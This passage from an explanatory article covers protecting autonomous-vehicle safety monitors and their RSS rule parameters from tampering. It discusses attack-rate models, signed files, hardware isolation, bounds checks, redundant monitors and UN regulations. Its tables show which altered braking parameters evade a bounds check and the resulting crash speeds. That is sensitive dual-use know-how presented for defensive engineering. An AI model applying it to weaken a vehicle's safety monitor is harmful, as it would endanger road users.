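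Because the model combines controller and monitor failures, completely disabling a monitor that had prevented 90% of the controller's accidents would increase accidents tenfold. A tenfold rise could also come from partly disabling a better monitor, so that it prevented 90% instead of 99%. The monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested had coverage of 57% to 76% in light traffic, so losing it would multiply crashes by 2.3 to 4.2, and losing a better monitor would multiply them by more.

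These factors assume that tampering only removes protection. The overall rise in accident risk can be larger if the corrupted monitor also overrides good commands. It is smaller if somebody weakens the following-distance rule but leaves the rules for pedestrians and junctions alone.

If tampering multiplies a car's accident rate by k for a share q of its driving time, its average accident rate is multiplied by 1 + q(k − 1). The table assumes that tampering disables the monitor completely and that the car is equally likely to meet danger at any time.

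| Share of accidents the intact monitor prevents | Compromised 0.01% of the time | Compromised 1% of the time | Always compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 1.0001 | 1.01 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1.0009 | 1.09 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 1.99 | 100 |

With the attack and reset rates that Kosari and colleagues chose, q is 99.8% in the long run. Their 14% is therefore close to an estimate of what happens when the monitor is already corrupted. It is not a forecast for an ordinary car, which is very unlikely to be attacked successfully every 20 hours.

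### Nobody knows how often attacks succeed

Kosari and colleagues state that their attack parameters are "not based on any empirical data" and suggest looking for data or varying the parameters over a plausible range.

An earlier paper, *Stochastic modeling of safety and security of the e-Motor, an ASIL-D device* (Popov, 2015), assumed a rate of 0.001 attacks per hour, a hundredth of the rate in the later study. Neither study had data to support its rate. The 2015 paper modelled an electric motor controller in which an attacker alters the stored file that defines the device's safe state. As with an altered RSS rule set, the change has no effect until the device needs the file. The original safety analysis had missed this type of attack.

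With that lower rate in the corrected calculation, and half of the attacks still succeeding, the chance of an accident in 100 hours falls from 14% to about 2.5%, barely above the 2.1% without attacks. Over a longer period the lower rate helps much less, because a compromised car still goes an average of 10,000 hours before a reset, so it is compromised 83% of the time. If the reset came after 24 hours instead, that share would fall to about 1.2%, and tampering would raise the average accident rate by only about a tenth. How quickly somebody notices and repairs the damage can therefore matter as much as how often attacks succeed.

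Popov doubted that better records would solve the problem, since past attacks reveal little about what the next adversary will do. He proposed using ordinary safety analysis to work out what an attack could change, then testing a wide range of attack rates to see which ones make the risk unacceptable. This seems the most sensible use of such models, because developers can learn how rare successful tampering has to be, although they still won't know whether it is that rare.

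More recent work does not provide a rate of tampering either. *Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks* (2025) uses expert judgements to estimate an 83.3% probability of disrupted vehicle functions, but does not tie that probability to a number of driving hours. *Safeguarding Connected Autonomous Vehicle Communication* (2025) cites more than 126 reported cyber incidents against autonomous vehicles. Its examples include a Nissan Leaf app and weaknesses in BMW and Tesla cars, so the count does not measure how often anyone tampers with a safety monitor. Calculating a rate would also require the number of vehicles and the hours they drove.

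Other researchers have concentrated on the consequences of attacks. Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues note in *A Quantitative Methodology for Systemic Impact Assessment of Cyber Threats* that current practice under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cyber-security standard, rates the impact of threats qualitatively. They use simulation to measure how an attack on connected vehicles affects the wider traffic network. Kosari's doctoral thesis, *Cyber-Resilience of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025), models vehicles under attack with different defences in place. Such models can compare defences even when the attack rate is uncertain, provided the comparison holds across the plausible range of rates.

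Even an accurate average accident rate would not show how accidents cluster in time, and they can cluster because cars of the same model often run the same software. Suppose a whole fleet is compromised for one week in a year and its accident rate rises tenfold that week. The average rate for the year rises by only 17%, the same as if each car had been compromised for one week but at different times of the year. But during the week when the whole fleet is compromised, it has as many accidents as it would normally have in ten weeks.

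## How the rules can be protected

At 30 m/s, changing b_min from 4 to 8 m/s² in the distance formula cuts the gap the monitor accepts from 69.9 m to 11.4 m. Engineers have ways to block such a change, detect it, limit its effect or undo it. Each method covers part of the problem, and most depend on software or hardware that may have flaws.

### Signed files and verified start-up

A digital signature lets a car check who issued a rule set. The manufacturer computes the signature from the rule set and a secret key, and the car checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes a single digit, the check fails, and nobody without the secret key can produce a new signature that passes. The signature has to cover the parameter file as well as the program, because a change to b_min leaves the program untouched.

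A valid signature proves where a file came from, but not that it suits the car. A genuine rule set for a model with better brakes would pass the signature check, and so would an old one that the manufacturer withdrew because of an error. To prevent this, the signed file must include the vehicle variant and a version number, and the car must refuse versions older than the one installed. Neither the signature nor these additions help if an adversary obtains the secret key.

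The code that checks signatures can also have flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) describes one that an AI model found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge certificates, the signed files that prove a website's identity. A patch is now available, but devices that haven't received it are still vulnerable.

Verified start-up repeats the signature check whenever the computer starts. A small program built into the chip, called the root of trust, checks the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the monitor and its rule set have loaded. Rules that somebody altered while the car was parked do not load.

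All of these protections depend on the root of trust, the first link in the chain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a flaw in Caliptra, a security design for chips, that could have let the root of trust run unverified firmware. Caliptra's developers have fixed the flaw, which was in the update process. A flaw there is a problem because that process must be able to replace the software that everything else protects.

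Verified start-up also does nothing about changes made later, and a robotaxi may drive all day between restarts.

### Protection while the car is moving

Isolated hardware gives the monitor its own processor and memory. The controller has to send commands to the monitor but doesn't need to write to its rules, so the hardware can block those writes. Then b_min stays at 4 m/s² even if an adversary takes over the whole controller. Curran and colleagues describe a similar idea in AVGuardian, which finds AV software modules with more permissions than they need and restricts them.

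Isolation protects the rules but not the monitor's inputs. The monitor may still read an object list that arrives over the car's internal network, and Kosari and colleagues note that the common network design, CAN, has no authentication, so a receiver cannot verify who sent a message. Engineers can add authentication, but it takes some computing time. An isolated monitor also needs a way to receive approved updates, and whoever controls that route can bypass the isolation.

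A run-time integrity check looks for changes to the rules after start-up. At regular intervals, it computes a short fingerprint of the rules in memory and compares it with the fingerprint of the approved set. It has to examine the copy the monitor is using, since the file on disk may be intact even when that copy has been changed. The check should also run on separate hardware, because an intrusion that changes the rules could otherwise disable the check too.

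A developer could add test cases with known results. Under the approved rules, two cars at 30 m/s are too close at 69 m and far enough apart at 71 m. If the monitor gives any other result, the formula, a parameter or the processor has changed. But these cases only test car-following at one speed. Detecting a missing pedestrian rule would require a test case with a pedestrian, and detecting a weakened response would require testing how hard the monitor brakes.

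The car also needs a plan for when a check fails while it is driving at 30 m/s. Stopping in the lane is dangerous, and so is continuing with rules that somebody may have altered. A sensible compromise is for the car to switch to a small emergency rule set with cautious values, stored in read-only memory, until it can leave the road.

### What a bounds check catches

A bounds check rejects any parameter outside a fixed range. It remains useful after other defences have failed, as long as the ranges are stored where an adversary cannot edit them.

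Suppose, for illustration, that a developer allows 0.2 to 1 s for ρ, 1 to 4 m/s² for a_max, 3 to 5 m/s² for b_min and 7 to 12 m/s² for b_max. The approved values are 0.3 s, 2, 4 and 8 m/s², and the ranges leave room for different cars and regions. The table shows what happens at 30 m/s if somebody alters the distance formula but not the car's real behaviour. The front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the AV brakes at 4 m/s², the minimum the monitor requires.

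| Altered value in the formula | Accepted gap | Worst-case impact | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b_min = 8 m/s² | 11.4 m | 35 km/h | Yes |
| b_min = 6 m/s² | 30.9 m | 57 km/h | Yes |
| b_max = 4 m/s² | 13.6 m | 39 km/h | Yes |
| ρ = 0 | 56.3 m | 38 km/h | Yes |
| b_min = 5 m/s² | 46.5 m | 49 km/h | No |
| b_max = 7 m/s² | 61.8 m | 29 km/h | No |
| ρ = 0.2 s | 65.3 m | 22 km/h | No |
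| b_min = 5, b_max = 7, a_max = 1 m/s², ρ = 0.2 s | 32.9 m | 59 km/h | No |

The check catches crude changes but misses smaller ones, and four small changes together produce a harder impact than any single change in the table. The bounds do guarantee that no combination of permitted values can bring the accepted gap below 32.9 m at this speed. At that distance, the front car has to brake at more than about 4.8 m/s² to cause a collision, compared with 3.9 m/s² at 11.4 m.

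The most cautious permitted values, by contrast, give a gap of 187 m. An AV using them would brake for cars so far ahead that the driver behind would not understand why.

Checking values against each other helps more than narrowing the ranges. The monitor's braking response must be at least as strong as the b_min in its distance formula. This test rejects b_min = 5 m/s² when the response is still 4 m/s², so it also rejects the four-value combination. If b_min stays at 4 m/s², the smallest gap that passes both tests is 55.7 m, with a worst-case impact of 38 km/h. The developer can also require ρ to be no shorter than the response time measured on the vehicle.

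Ordinary software also has settings that are acceptable separately but harmful together. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an analysis of 25 open-source projects, which accepted a total of 162 combinations of settings whose effects their documentation did not explain. In one case, a setting required users to prove their identity with certificates, but another silently turned that requirement off, and nobody noticed for more than twenty years.

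A bounds check on parameters does not detect a changed formula. The developer can address this by also setting a minimum for the calculated safe distance, such as 60 m for two cars at 30 m/s. That minimum would stop every change in the table except b_max = 7 m/s² and ρ = 0.2 s.

### A second monitor of different design

An adversary who weakens one monitor achieves less if another, with its own rules, can also brake. The second monitor can be very simple. For example, it could brake whenever the car ahead is less than one second away, or 30 m at 30 m/s. If the main monitor's limit were cut to 11.4 m, the simple one would still intervene at 30 m. That is much better than 11.4 m but well short of the RSS guarantee, because the AV would hit a front car that braked harder than about 4.7 m/s².

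If either of two monitors can brake the car, an attacker can cause needless braking by making one of them too strict. If the car brakes only when both agree, an attacker can disable the protection by weakening one of them. Adding a third monitor and using a majority vote avoids both problems. All of these arrangements fail if the monitors accept updates signed with the same key, because an attacker who stole that key could change every monitor.

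Kosari and colleagues warn that making the monitor reliable and able to withstand intrusions may not be enough, because an adversary can also attack the car's perception system.

### Restoring the rules and recording changes

Periodic restoration replaces the rules with a clean copy whether or not anyone suspects tampering. Its value depends on how often attacks succeed. With one success every 20 hours on average, as Kosari and colleagues assume, a car that restored its rules after every 24 hours of driving would still be compromised about 42% of the time. At one successful attack per 2,000 hours, the share would be about 0.6%. (This assumes that restoration always works.)

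Restoring the rules does not close the route the adversary used, so they can make the same alteration again the next day. The clean copy also needs protection, preferably in read-only memory, because if an adversary altered it, restoring from it would install the altered rules. Kosari and colleagues cite work on systems that recover both on a schedule and in response to an intrusion. A car could do the same, as long as it restarts its monitor only when parked.

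Logs help people find tampering that the other defences missed. For each override, the car can record the fingerprint of the rule set in use. Crash investigators could then tell which rules the monitor applied, which a verdict of "safe" alone does not show. A manufacturer can also compare fingerprints across a fleet to find any car that differs from others with the same software version. The fingerprint should come from a component outside the monitor, and the car should send the log elsewhere promptly. Otherwise, whoever changed the rules may be able to change the record too.

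### Rules that have to change

The simplest protection would be to put the whole rule set in read-only memory when the car is built. This would prevent anyone from shortening the following distance, but it would also prevent corrections. The original RSS analysis missed collisions in mid-braking, which Koopman and colleagues pointed out two years later. A car built in 2017 with unchangeable rules would still have that flaw.

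The assumed braking rate also differs by region. With the German assumption that cars ahead brake at up to 10 m/s², the safe gap in the motorway example is 81 m, so a car brought in from a country that assumes 8 m/s² needs a new value. A car may also need new values if a garage fits different brakes. The monitor's software will need security patches too, probably more often than in the past. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic used an AI model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 issues, and that maintainers are struggling to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them.

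A reasonable compromise is to make the most powerful changes the hardest to make. Changing the formulas or the outer bounds could require a visit to a workshop. Regional values could arrive over the air in a signed file, but only within those bounds. The car could make small temporary adjustments by itself.

Rules are harder to protect when they have to be adjusted temporarily. Hoffmann and colleagues' Safety Enforcement Unit, which prepares for a loss of braking, keeps a fixed set of default parameters and calculates adjusted ones while the car is moving. It changes the limits on sideways acceleration and braking when a fault threatens the steering, and changes a_max when a fault threatens the throttle. If the brakes may soon fail, the car brakes harder than b_min. The unit adjusts only the AV's own parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the RSS proof still holds.

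A manufacturer can sign the default values and the program that adjusts them, but it cannot sign the values the car calculates while driving. Those values also depend on live fault data, so the fault data need protection too. For example, a false message that the throttle has failed could set a_max to zero, which would reduce the safe gap from 69.9 m to about 65 m. If the car can still accelerate, it could hit the car ahead at 22 km/h in the worst case.

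The system could let the car lengthen its safe distances but not shorten them. That would stop the false throttle message from doing harm. But a false warning that the brakes will fail in five seconds would still make an AV travelling at 30 m/s brake at 6 m/s² for no reason, which can also cause harm.

Fixed bounds are useful even without an adversary. Hoffmann and colleagues multiply the default steering and throttle limits by a factor that, as printed, is zero when no fault is expected and at least one when a fault is approaching. This looks like a mistake, because the calculation would give a healthy car no steering capacity and a failing car at least its normal capacity. They presumably meant a factor that falls from one to zero as the fault approaches. Checking that the adjusted limit equals the default in a healthy car, and never exceeds it in any car, would expose the error.

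### Signatures that must last as long as the car

The same conflict affects the signatures. A car sold today may still be on the road in fifteen or twenty years. If someone learns to forge its type of signature in that time, the car will accept a forged rule set as genuine. A manufacturer that puts the signature check in read-only memory protects the check from tampering but cannot replace it.

The best-known threat of this kind is a quantum computer large enough to forge RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the most widely used types. In August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST advises organisations to move to such methods.

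A manufacturer can use ML-DSA from the start. But it is much newer than RSA, so researchers have had less time to look for weaknesses in it, and nobody can promise that it will stay secure for twenty years.

It is safer to build cars that can also change their signature method. The car has to receive the new method while the old one is still trustworthy, because otherwise it cannot verify that the new one is genuine.

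### Why verified code does not protect stored values

A manufacturer could use a computer-checked proof to show that the monitor's code computes the RSS distance correctly. This would remove many bugs but would not protect b_min. Strauss and Mitsch proved the following-distance rule for every b_min between zero and b_max, so their theorem also holds for unapproved values in that range. Verified code will return 69.9 m when b_min is 4 m/s² and, just as reliably, 12.1 m when it is 7.9 m/s². Writing b_min into the program would not help much either, since somebody might alter the memory that holds the program.

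Formal verification can protect the values indirectly if a developer proves that the monitor's software writes to the rule set only after the signature check has passed, and that the update code rejects old versions. Until recently, such proofs took so much expert work that few projects attempted them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's Claude model proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

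In that project, Claude turned existing tests, which try large numbers of inputs, into mathematical specifications. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in the libraries would not crash under stated conditions, and a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* says the work exposed bugs that testing had missed for years, including one that appeared only with about 64 MB of input. The proofs cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a model of Linux, so a monitor with several threads or a different processor would need further work.

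The fall in cost makes it realistic to verify the small programs on which the other defences depend, such as the root of trust and the signature checker. The flaws in Caliptra and wolfSSL show why that is worth doing. But the developer still has to specify what the code should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become cheaper, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their point is sound. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that even verified programs may behave in ways their designers did not anticipate.

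Anthropic's bug tests suggest that an AI model finds more bugs when it is given the rule the software should follow. Help Net Security describes a trial with 21 known bugs, each of which broke such a rule. Using informal correctness proofs, the model found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. For an RSS monitor, a developer might write down the rule that the response never brakes more gently than the safety condition assumes, which both people and AI tools could then check.

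### What the regulations require

Two UN regulations cover much of this protection, Regulation 155 on cyber security and Regulation 156 on software updates. According to Zastrow (2021), the purpose of Regulation 156 is to ensure that a vehicle's software complies with its type approval and continues to do so. In the EU, Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all newly registered vehicles since July 2024. Regulation 156 entered into force on 22 January 2021 (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021).

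According to Intecs Solutions (2021), Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect the delivery of updates and ensure that they are authentic and unaltered. The manufacturer must also protect the software identification numbers and make them readable from the vehicle. If an update fails, the car must be able to restore its functions, which UL describes as a return to the previous state. A car that can return its monitor to an earlier rule set after a failed update must still reject an old one at any other time.

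ISO/SAE 21434 is the industry's standard for managing cyber-security risk throughout a vehicle's life. It describes how engineers can identify and treat threats but does not prescribe particular defences. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* says that Regulation 155 corresponds closely to this standard and that Regulation 156 most closely matches ISO 24089.

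Of these provisions, the entry on falsified settings in UNECE's list of threats appears to apply most directly to a monitor's parameters, and it would cover a change to b_min. But it does not mention safety monitors, set bounds on a parameter, or require the safety condition and the response to be consistent. The 2026 regulation on driverless systems relies heavily on the safety case, so a manufacturer that uses the RSS proof in its safety case would need to explain how it protects the rules that the proof describes.

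GlobalAutoRegs lists a May 2026 document in which a UN working group discusses how to apply software identification numbers across more regulations. The group also reviewed the cyber-security and software requirements in the global rules for automated driving, and it may consider the approval of individual components. If a monitor could be approved separately, an inspector could compare a particular device and its rule set with the approved version.
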